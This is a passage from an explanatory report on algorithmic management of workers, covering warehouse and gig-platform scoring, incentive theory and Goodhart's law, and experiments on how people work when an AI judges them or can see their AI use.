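Drivers have done something similar on a larger scale. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport would all switch off their apps for a minute or two before flights landed. The apps registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers switched their apps back on to get the higher fares. They were manipulating a price rather than a performance score, but they used the same method of coordinating to give the software false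 information in large enough numbers to change what it did.

### Ratings, acceptance rates and deactivation

Gig platforms have no supervisors on site, so they rely on customers and the app's own records. Customers typically give a driver or courier a star rating, which the platform averages. Many apps also track an acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs that the worker takes. A driver who gets 50 offers and turns down 10 has an acceptance rate of 80 percent, even if all 10 were long trips for poor pay. These figures can affect who gets bonuses or better jobs. At worst, the platform closes the worker's account, which is called deactivation. This is much like being fired, except that platforms usually treat workers as self-employed, with fewer rights to contest the decision. The law here is changing. The CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* announces a penalty of nearly €825 million against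 Uber in a case about automated decisions.

For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people with a stake in ride-hailing, delivery and home services. Workers said they did not understand how the apps assigned jobs, set pay or produced ratings. They resented penalties for things they could not control, such as traffic. Some penalties could wipe out a week's income. Other interviewees said platforms deactivated workers without due process. Workers who wanted to dispute a decision with a person often got a chatbot instead.

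Most of the workers believed that people were making these decisions behind the app. They may have been partly right, since people write the rules, but this belief led them to look for a manager to persuade when there might not have been one. Kumar and Narayanan also found benefits. The apps gave some people steady earnings after unemployment, and new workers could sign up and start earning within hours, which had once taken days. With so few interviews, the study can show what kinds of problems occur but not how often. One of its authors used to work for an Indian gig platform, which probably helped with the inside detail.

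Star ratings can become inflated even when nobody cheats. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online marketplace for freelance work, where the average rating rose from about 3.7 stars out of five in 2007 to about 4.85 in 2016. Better work could not fully explain the rise. Clients knew a low rating would hurt the freelancer and felt bad about giving one. As more of them gave five stars, four stars began to seem insulting, which made an honest four even harder to give. Clients were more candid when the marketplace also asked for private feedback.

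Inflated ratings don't distinguish well between workers, because the score mostly measures who has been unlucky with a client. Suppose a freelancer has 19 five-star ratings and one one-star rating from an angry client. Her average is 4.8, below the marketplace average of 4.85, while a mediocre freelancer whose clients are too polite to complain has a perfect 5.

One freelancing platform introduced a secret scoring formula to distinguish between workers better than ordinary ratings could. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, followed freelancers on the platform for more than three years after it had introduced the formula. They knew that the score affected their chances of getting work, but not what would raise it. Some experimented with how they worked to see whether their score changed. Others did less on the platform for fear of damaging a score they could not repair. Their response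 depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had already dropped.

Secrecy makes a score harder to game deliberately, but it also prevents people from improving in the way the score is supposed to encourage. A freelancer who turns down work out of caution doesn't help the platform. Workers also still try to guess how they are scored. Cheon and Erickson found warehouse workers sharing what they knew online, and they cite earlier research on freelancers who did the same to work out their job-success scores.

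### What the employers got for it

Good public estimates of how much software scoring adds to output are hard to find. According to Amazon's internal auditing software, which a junior manager showed to the Senate HELP Committee, workers who use the games on their workstation screens become 20 percent more productive over time than those who don't. Workers progress faster in the games when they work faster. Amazon says that the games are voluntary and not intended to make people work faster. If they are voluntary, keen or quick workers may be more likely to play, and the games could account for much less than the full 20 percent.

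The evidence that monitoring reduces idle time is stronger. When Amazon stopped tracking rates in March 2020, idle time rose. An employer could fairly count the increase as lost output, but Soteria's analysts counted it partly as rest. Workers could break up long stretches at high speed, which the analysts thought helped explain why injuries fell.

Software does give workers faster feedback. Some Amazon workers can see their rate at any moment, and one got a message during her shift that she ranked 8th of 63 packers. This could help someone learning the job, and it is better than hearing about a bad week a month later. But workers told the committee that they got advice on how to go faster and never on how to work safely.

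The other advantage of software is consistency. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, a conceptual paper with no new data, grants that software can judge more people more uniformly than managers can, but argues that it misses contributions such as mentoring and creative work. Warehouse software that counts a chocolate bar and a popcorn machine as one item each is consistent, but unfair to whoever gets the popcorn machines. A manager could allow for the difference. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that reaching 99.6 percent of the expected rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse.

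The stress on workers is easier to see. Some Amazon workers time themselves with a watch or keep a notebook in case a manager asks about a gap from days earlier. A 2020 internal report linked discipline for speed and errors to workers' fear of losing their jobs. Some of the pressure seems to have come from the company's management style rather than the software, because when Amazon paused write-ups for slowness, managers wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety instead.

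### From the scanner to the office

Much of this carries over to people who work with AI at a desk. Time tracking has already spread to professional jobs. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in evaluations why she took so long. She adjusted medication for patients with chronic illnesses and often had to bring in an interpreter. A timer can't distinguish an interpreted conversation from wasted time, just as Amazon's software can't distinguish a broken conveyor belt from a long chat. An AI grader that reads the whole conversation could in principle do better, because the reason for the delay may appear in it.

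Ranking office workers against each other would also work much as it does in a warehouse. If everyone in a team gets the same AI tool and writes twice as many reports, somebody is still in the slowest 5 percent. Office workers who face a secret score will presumably swap theories about it, as freelancers do.

Rating inflation is less certain to carry over to AI grading. On the freelance marketplace, it came from clients who did not want to hurt anyone, and an AI grader has no such reluctance. Scores could still cluster near the top if everyone's AI tool learned to produce whatever the rubric rewards.

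The biggest difference is how much effort it takes to produce something that scores well. A scan is hard to fake because it refers to a physical object. If a worker scans a book onto a shelf but leaves it on the floor, the next person sent to fetch it will find it missing. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that mismatches between the stock and the records were Amazon's biggest issue, so the company has good reason to look for them. Workers can still save seconds with printed barcodes, but they can't record ten times as many parcels without somebody noticing that the parcels aren't there.

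A polished report has no built-in check on its conclusions, so errors may go unnoticed until someone relies on it, perhaps months after the worker's appraisal. Output is also easier to inflate in an office, where handing in three times as many reports may only require asking an AI tool for them, while a warehouse worker who wants a higher rate mostly has to move faster and eventually tires or gets hurt.

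## Why do scores distort work, and what changes when AI makes output cheap?

A picker who scans barcodes from a printer on her cart is doing what Amazon's software counts, which isn't quite what Amazon wants. Management scholars and economists wrote about this problem decades before LLMs. Their work explains why paying people by a score changes what they do, and suggests when AI tools will make the problem worse.

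### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a well-known 1975 article, describes the health-claims division of an American insurance company. The company wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who got too little complained, but those who got too much often kept quiet. Staff also had to pay a certain share of claims within two days, which left little time to ask doctors for clarification. New employees soon learned to pay a claim when in doubt.

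The division's pay rises had a similar flaw. Outstanding workers got 5 percent, nearly everyone else got 4, and people guilty of gross negligence got 3. But a worker who was absent or late three times in six months lost the entire 4 or 5 percent. The company hoped for good work but put its strongest incentive on attendance. The attendance rule could also encourage absence. It counted occasions, not days, so someone already off sick and close to the limit had a reason to stay home longer.

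Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that looks inconsistent can be sensible. The insurer did want both speed and accuracy. But this defence seems to hold only if something besides pay, such as professional pride or an attentive supervisor, protects the unrewarded goal. The phrase "pay it out" suggests that the claims division had too little of either.

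Economists modeled the idea later. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the observation that incentive pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties, as well as how hard they work. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A factory worker on piece rates may produce more but neglect the machine. When two tasks compete for the same hours, the harder one is to measure, the weaker the incentive on the other should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the job well.

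Ana, the support agent, has two such tasks. Her employer can easily count the replies she sends, but can't easily see how carefully she checks the drafts. Paying per reply would pull her attention away from checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Someone else would then check Ana's drafts, and would have to read each customer's message too.

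*Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1996) explains Kerr's argument alongside George Baker's 1992 model, in which a good measure gets people to work hard when hard work is worth most to the firm. Suppose Ana has one customer who has forgotten a password and another who has to pay 60 employees by five o'clock and can't. Ana knows that ten extra minutes matter far more to the second customer, but a rubric that awards both chats the same points gives her no reason to spend them there. Even if her average score rose and fell with the average value of her work, the rubric could still steer her effort badly.

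Incentives can still work. Gibbons cites a study by Edward Lazear in which car windshield installers produced more after their employer switched from hourly wages to piece rates. That job is narrow, and the employer can count most of what it wants. Investment banks, by contrast, decide a substantial part of traders' pay by judgment, even though they can measure much of a trader's performance every day.

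### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which often occur together. Only one of them requires somebody to exploit the measure.

Noise is the simplest reason scores distort work. If a score is partly luck, the people at the top of the ranking are on average both good and lucky. Suppose a call centre's agents pass 80 percent of their chats on average, their true rates typically differ from that by about 9 points, and a supervisor checks 20 chats each. Chance alone typically moves a score based on 20 chats by about 9 points too. The best guess for an agent who passes all 20 is then a true rate of about 90 percent, and her score will probably fall next month even if her work doesn't change. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of choosing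 basketball players by height alone, and notes that this form of the problem looks the easiest to correct. An employer can treat extreme scores as partly luck, but can't remove the error entirely, because any inexact measure has some.

Extremes cause more trouble, because a proxy may track value over the range the employer first checked but not beyond it. When people write their own replies, an agent who acknowledges a customer's frustration is probably paying attention, so a point for empathy makes sense. A drafting assistant can put such a sentence into every message, even when a customer has only asked for an invoice number. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of failure to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design range. The failure can be sudden, so a rubric that worked well last year may fail with little warning.

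A score can distort work when an employer mistakes a sign of good work for its cause. Rippling's Talent Signal ran this risk by using high performers' habits as its standard. If the best salespeople ask many questions, it's probably because they want to understand the customer. A colleague who learns that questions raise the rating can ask more of them and ignore the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with answer length in AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a system that rewards length gets longer answers that are no better. Managers who are impressed by thick reports run into this too.

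People can deliberately manipulate a measure only if they know what it is, and they do so when they want something different from their employer. In 1992 Sears abolished a plan that paid its car mechanics a commission on repair profits, after mechanics had misled customers into approving repairs they didn't need. Pay with a threshold gives people an extra reason to manipulate the measure. Division managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, and Gibbons reports that they shifted the timing of shipments to deliver steady growth, at some cost to the firm. Ana's $300 bonus for reaching 80 percent also has a threshold, so a few extra points are worth a lot to her in a month when she is heading for 79 but nothing when she is heading for 95. If she knows the rubric, she can paste it into a chatbot and ask for a reply that satisfies every item.

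*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. AI tools plausibly make large gaps more common, since a chatbot can pad a report with 50 pages in less time than a person needs to add a few.

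### A small model of cheap gaming

The following model uses invented numbers and is simpler than the published ones, but it illustrates why the relative effort of doing real work and gaming the score matters so much.

A worker does an amount *a* of real work, which is worth *a* to the employer, and an amount *g* of gaming, which is worth nothing. The employer sees only their sum, the score *a* + *g*, and pays a bonus of *b* per point.

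Real work takes a²/(2k) of the worker's time and effort, and gaming takes cg²/2. Both amounts rise faster the more she does. A higher k makes real work easier, and a lower c makes gaming easier. She adds real work until the time and effort for one more unit are worth as much to her as the bonus it earns, at a = kb. By the same reasoning, she games the score up to g = b/c.

The bonus only moves money from the employer to the worker, so their combined gain is the value of the real work minus both costs. Substituting the worker's choices gives kb − kb²/2 − b²/(2c), which is largest when b = kc/(kc + 1).

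| | k | c | Bonus | Real work | Gaming | Score | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Gaming gets cheap, same bonus** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | −0.8 |
| **Gaming gets cheap, best bonus** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Both get cheaper, best bonus** | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.6 |

Before AI, the best bonus is 0.8 per point and the worker scores 1. An AI tool then makes gaming much easier, and the employer leaves the bonus unchanged. The score rises to 4, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard, but the real work hasn't changed. Value minus costs drops from 0.4 to −0.8. The worker is better off because she collects 3.2 in bonuses at a cost of 1.6, while the employer pays that 3.2 for work worth 0.8.

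Once gaming takes that little effort, the employer's best option with this score is to cut the bonus to 0.2 per point. The score then returns to its original value of 1, but real work makes up only a fifth of it, down from four fifths. In this model, the best bonus per point always equals the share of the score that comes from real work.

AI doesn't have this effect in the last row, where it cuts the cost of any given amount of real work or gaming to a quarter. The best bonus is 0.8 again, and value minus costs is four times what it was before AI. The harm in the second row comes from AI lowering the cost of gaming more than the cost of real work. The score is 4 in both rows, so an employer who sees only the scores can't tell which has happened.

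Which case is closer to reality probably depends on what the score measures. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied moderately reduced the time it took to solve customers' problems. The effort needed to write a polite, well-organised paragraph has fallen much more. A rubric that rewards such paragraphs is therefore closer to the second row than one based on whether the customer got into her account.

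The model puts no ceiling on scores, whereas a rubric stops at 100 percent. With a ceiling, easy gaming would waste less effort, but everyone would end up with the same score and the employer would learn nothing from it. The model also assumes that workers do no real work without a bonus, which is too cynical about most people, and that gaming takes no time away from real work, which is too optimistic. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version gaming can take time from real work, and there is some field evidence that it does. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where salespeople sold 7 percent more after managers halved a quota for AI queries.

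AI may also help the employer. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) argues from theory and simulations that AI could give employers more precise information about workers' effort and ability, which would allow better contracts. In the small model, a grader that recognises padding makes gaming harder and raises c. However, the paper's basic model assumes that workers can't manipulate what the AI reports, which is the point in dispute. An extension allows manipulation and deters it with detection and fines. This works if the employer catches enough of it, which depends on how well an AI grader can tell real work from an imitation.

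### When a good application stops meaning anything

When AI makes output easier to produce, it also affects what employers can learn from effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a difficult action can reveal ability if able people find it easier than others do. The action needn't be useful in itself.

Suppose a tailored job application is worth $10 more to the applicant than a generic one because it improves her chances. Writing it takes $6 worth of time for a strong programmer, who understands the job at once, and $14 worth for a weak one. Only the strong programmer will write one, so a client can use it to identify her, even if he doesn't care about the writing itself. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $1 for both, they will both send tailored applications, and the client can no longer use the applications to tell the programmers apart.

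Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this argument on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people bid for short jobs. They studied hiring rather than appraisal, and only for small coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Their data cover roughly 61,000 job posts from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could also see which applications came from an AI writing tool the site introduced in April 2023.

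The researchers had an LLM grade how well each application fitted its job. It answered nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post, and the answers gave a score from 0 to 18. Questions about tailoring counted double, and an application lost all its tailoring points if it was almost identical to another by the same person. On a small sample, the LLM's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The researchers measured effort as the time from a worker's first click on the job post to the application. Even before ChatGPT, this averaged only about a minute and a half.

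Even so, the letters were informative. When the same worker spent longer on an application, it usually scored higher, and among hired workers, those who had spent longer were more likely to receive a five-star rating. The table compares applications from before ChatGPT with those from late March 2024 onwards.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average application score, out of 18** | 5.16 | 7.50 |
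| **Cut in asking price with the same effect on hiring as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score** | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| **Change in a hired worker's chance of a five-star finish, per extra point** | +1.7 percentage points | about zero |

Applications from the site's own AI tool had an average score of 11.88, which few people had reached unaided. Among these applications, those that took longer tended to score lower. Scores were more spread out than before, but differences in score no longer helped much in predicting who would do the job well.

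The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63 between the two periods, and more of them came from newcomers, so the whole decline can't be attributed to AI. The timing still suggests that AI played a part. Before ChatGPT, among applications that the client seemed to have considered, a rise of three points went with a 30 to 40 percent better chance of being hired. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT came out, and it fell to about 10 percent once the site had its own tool.

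Effort still predicted good work in the later period, but clients could no longer see it. If the site showed them how many minutes each applicant had spent, applicants would have a reason to leave the page open while doing something else.

To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without the information in written applications. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't make up for the loss by underbidding others. Average wages fell by 5 percent.

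Clients hired less able workers but paid them less, and came out very slightly ahead. The workers as a group were 4 percent worse off, even after counting the time they saved on writing. These figures describe an extreme case, since real clients still gave some attention to applications in 2024. They also depend on an estimate of ability inferred from workers' bids and effort, not from a test of their skills.

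Appraisal should be less vulnerable than this, because a manager usually has months of other evidence about an employee, whereas more than 99.9 percent of these applications came from people who had never worked for the client. But other evidence is not always informative. What clients could see about a freelancer outside the application, including reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3 percent of the estimated variation in ability. A manager who sits next to an employee will know much more than that, but one who knows remote staff mainly through their documents and chat transcripts is closer to the client's position.

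## Do people work differently when an AI is the judge?

The simple model of low-effort gaming assumes that a worker cares how much her bonus is worth but not who decides whether she gets it. Experiments suggest that the judge matters too. The participants were mostly freelancers, job applicants and people paid to take part in online studies, so the results are better evidence of how people respond when they first encounter an AI grader than of how they behave several years into a job.

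### Captions for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* reports the most direct test, a November 2024 experiment with 208 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. A randomly chosen 105 were told that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the other 103 were told that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other, and both were told to make the captions interesting, effortful and accurate.

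Participants got $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its image among captions assigned to the same kind of judge. Because bonuses depended on rank, lenient grading couldn't earn participants more bonuses as a group, so they had no reason to try less hard if they expected ChatGPT to grade leniently. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions from both groups.

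| | Expecting a human judge | Expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Average length** | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| **Average time per caption** | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| **Captions with pasted text** | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| **ChatGPT's average grade, out of 9** | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| **Students' average grade, out of 9** | 4.97 | 5.07 |

At equal length, both the students and ChatGPT gave higher grades to the captions written for a human than to those written for ChatGPT. The gap was 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much grades vary), enough to move a caption from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 42nd and the 45th. Without adjusting for length, the graders seem to disagree about which group did better, mostly because the students rewarded length more. An extra 100 characters raised the grade students gave by about 1 point and the grade ChatGPT gave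 by about 0.5. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which should have earned them about 0.22 points from the students, but they scored only 0.10 points higher.

An employer might not mind if people take less care with each sentence. The experiment is decent evidence that they did, but not that the employer ended up with a worse product. Comparing captions of equal length leaves out part of the effect, because the choice of judge also changed how long the captions were. Overall, the people who expected ChatGPT to grade them took 10 percent less time, and their captions were slightly better by the students' grades and slightly worse by ChatGPT's. Grading everything with ChatGPT also took a day's programming and cost $11.67, compared with $6,480 for the students.

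The researchers couldn't see what else participants had open on their screens, so they treated pasting as a sign of outside help. This wrongly counts people who draft a caption in a word processor and paste it in, and it misses people who retype a chatbot's suggestion. By this measure, expecting ChatGPT raised the use of outside tools by 9.7 percentage points, or 93 percent.

Asking people directly turned up less AI use, with only 13 of the 208 saying they had used a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered $1 for correctly guessing whether AI-detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 guessed that it would. Thirteen of those 29 had never pasted anything, so counting pastes probably misses some AI help. The guesses also pointed to more AI use among people who expected ChatGPT to judge their work.

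The near-doubling depends on fewer people than it seems to. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and they must have produced roughly three quarters of all the pasted captions. The gap between the groups equals about ten extra people pasting every caption, so some of it could be due to chance in who was assigned to which group.

Tool use doesn't explain the lower quality at equal length. The students gave pasted captions higher grades, so more pasting should have raised the average. ChatGPT also gave lower grades to the group that expected it to be the judge, whether or not a caption contained pasted text. Pasting explains the difference in speed. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long, and the groups' times don't differ when pasted and unpasted captions are compared separately.

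The researchers favour the explanation that people like pleasing a person. Participants rated how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, at an average of 4.41 out of 5 when the judge was human and 4.09 when it was ChatGPT. The explanation is plausible, but a gap of about a third of a point on a questionnaire can't show that wanting to please a person caused the difference in the captions.

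### Guessing what an AI wants

In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people also generally presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*).

One study used two real job advertisements for an event planner on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The advertisements differed only in whether an AI or a person would assess the applications. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). They described themselves as more analytical when an AI was the assessor, averaging 4.41 compared with 4.02 for a person, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment on Upwork, but they could in their online experiments, where the gap was 0.44 standard deviations among 513 people imagining a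 college application and 0.30 among 1,166 people chosen to resemble the US population.

Anyone can say "I'm analytical", so a ranking task was a harder test. Goergen and colleagues asked 1,789 people to rank eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, to qualify for a research pool. The ranks of the analytical qualities add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. This is a small effect, since two swaps between neighbouring qualities are enough to get from 18 to 16.

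Small shifts can still change who gets chosen. In another of the studies, people averaged 5.42 on a seven-point analytical scale when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, then 27 percent of participants would get in with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of them would probably have crossed that line even without a change of assessor, since most people's answers vary somewhat when they repeat a questionnaire.

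The cause seems to be a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. When participants first had to write down a reason an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. The belief can also be wrong. Zendesk's automatic scoring has a category for empathy, so a support agent who cut the sympathy from her replies to raise her score could lose a point.

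When they expected an AI to judge them, participants also described themselves as putting in less effort, being less creative, and paying less attention to ethical and social considerations. This fits the caption experiment, although Goergen and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. Their studies mainly measured how people present themselves, so the closest office equivalent is the year-end self-review. An employee who expects a chatbot to read hers might list her sales figures and leave out the week she spent helping a new colleague.

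### When a person can see the AI use

Workers also adapt to human judges, sometimes by using AI less than they should. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog, who also worked on the caption experiment, hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear and bicycle. After choosing a category, a worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Workers knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time, that a human-resources specialist would score them, and that 30 percent of them would get a second job at double the pay.

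The specialist would see only how many final answers a random third of the workers got right. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Making this visible reduced switching from 30.5 to 26.2 percent of images, and accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. Workers lost about as much accuracy as if they had rejected some of the AI's advice at random, and they did not become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. All the workers knew the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

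Almog models a worker's choice of whether to switch to the AI's answer as a cutoff. Suppose she believes her own answer is right with probability *p*, and the AI is right with probability *κ*. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the evaluator also penalizes her for relying on AI, she should switch only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty for one more point of reliance divided by the reward for one more point of accuracy.

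To see whether such a penalty exists, Almog had 93 returning workers take the specialist's place and rate other workers. The raters would earn more if the people they rated highly were accurate. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a rating by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at 0.36, the cutoff drops to 0.49. A worker who was 60 percent sure of her answer would then do better to keep it, even though the AI was more likely to be right. Most workers weren't that cautious. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 56 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when nobody could see them switch.

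Raters may have had reasons besides prejudice for the penalty. A worker who gets 80 percent right with few switches probably has a better eye than one who needed many, and a rater might expect that to help next time. The raters were fellow freelancers, not HR professionals. But telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records made no difference, and some workers said it only raised the expectations they had to meet.

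An audience can have this effect even when no money depends on its opinion. For *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog gave a similar task to 220 people on Prolific, who all had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half of them knew the caller would also review their AI use. This group used the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half and was 2.7 points less accurate.

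### Is the penalty real?

Workers have some reason to worry about how others will judge their AI use. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that using AI has social costs even though it can make people more productive. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Many workers respond by hiding their AI use, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers.

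Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 British participants 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the £1 bonuses that other people had earned by counting small pictures in grids. On average, participants destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of anyone who had used an LLM for every grid. Some of this may have had nothing to do with AI, because some people in such games destroy money for no obvious reason, but participants did destroy more when people had used the LLM more. People who reported that they hadn't used the LLM also lost more than people whose records showed that they hadn't.

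The penalty may be disappearing where everyone uses AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author, but a junior job title lowered both. Of the reviewers, 97.8 percent used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues also point out that in the research by Gai's team, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI, and adopters showed almost none.

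Some reviewers in the Microsoft study may not have noticed the note, and the company's engineers may be unusually relaxed about AI coding tools because Microsoft sells them. Still, the comparison between adopters and non-adopters at another company is consistent with the Microsoft result. The penalty probably depends more on local habits than on lasting dislike of AI, and employers that reward frequent AI use may already have reversed it.

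### Does an AI judge remove the restraint?

These results may share one explanation. People may hold back from using AI because they worry that a person would think less of them, and stop holding back when the judge is an AI because they don't have that worry. The near-doubling of pasting in the caption experiment and the effect of the video call both fit this explanation.

But *Barriers to AI Adoption* didn't test an AI judge. Almog compared a human judge who could see the AI use with one who couldn't. In the caption experiment, the instructions mentioned grading the captions but not checking how people had produced them. A participant would have held back out of embarrassment only if she thought a graduate student would recognise a chatbot's prose and dislike it. She might instead have pasted more when ChatGPT was the grader because she expected it to like its own style, or because she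 cared less about the job. All three explanations predict more pasting when ChatGPT is the grader.

A better test would vary both whether the judge is a human or an AI and whether the judge can see the worker's AI use. If embarrassment is the reason, workers should use AI less when a human judge can see it, but visibility to an AI judge should make little difference. None of these experiments included that comparison.

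Workers graded by an AI usually still have a human audience. At Mimecast, AI agents report each employee's AI use to a manager, who writes the review. Goergen and colleagues tested a mixed arrangement in which an AI handled the early stages and a person made the final decision. In the ranking task, which measured how analytical people claimed to be, the median was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a person alone. The task didn't measure AI use, but the result suggests that people partly adjust to whoever they think is involved. An AI judge probably weakens the restraint on using AI when no person will read the work, but there is little reason to expect that restraint to disappear when a manager receives the score and a record of AI use.

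### Lower pay without a revolt

Workers don't automatically resent an AI judge, even a harsh one. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. After each round, a manager rated them beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

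| Manager | Average bonus per round | Rated "advanced" | Perceived fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skilled human player** | 29 cents | 46% | |
| **Human with advice from an AI** | 26 cents | 31% | No detected difference |
| **AI using human-defined rules** | 18 cents | 1% | No detected difference |
| **AI trained on ratings of game videos** | 11 cents | 1% | Both lower |

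The rule-based AI paid about 40 percent less than human managers, but workers did not report feeling less fairly treated or less motivated. People who got a lower rating than they had given themselves tended to feel wronged under a human manager but minded less under the rule-based AI, perhaps because a program's low rating doesn't feel like a personal insult. The other AI paid 60 percent less, and workers no longer tolerated the cut. It also used a different method, so the size of the cut may not be the only reason.

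The 40 percent applies only to the bonus. Everyone also got $7.80 for taking part, so over three rounds the rule-based AI reduced a worker's total pay by only about 4 percent. Workers couldn't talk to each other, so they had no obvious way to find out that players with human managers were earning more. The study measured motivation by asking four questions about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, not by measuring how hard people worked. The estimated effect on motivation was negative for both AIs, but the rule-based AI's effect was about half as large as the other's and too small to distinguish from chance.

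The experiment is evidence against the idea that people will rebel against any AI manager, but it is much weaker evidence that employees would put up with a large pay cut. The British call-centre agents whom Pannini and Benassi surveyed had colleagues to compare scores with and unions to complain to, and some were unhappy about unexplained drops in their scores.

### From an hour online to a lasting job

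The caption task took 75 minutes on average, the Minecraft study about 40 and Almog's Upwork job about 30. People had time to react to a judge, but not to learn how it evaluates work. The caption writers' bonuses depended on how they ranked against everyone else, so they had no results to learn from while they worked.

It is hard to predict how much the restraint on using AI matters in a lasting job. Almog argues that it should be stronger there, because people care more about the opinion of a boss they will see again than about a stranger's. That seems right where AI use is frowned upon, but people at a company like Microsoft may no longer have much reason to be embarrassed about it. The share of people who paste is also likely to go out of date quickly, since the caption experiment took place in 2024 and AI tools have since become better and more familiar.

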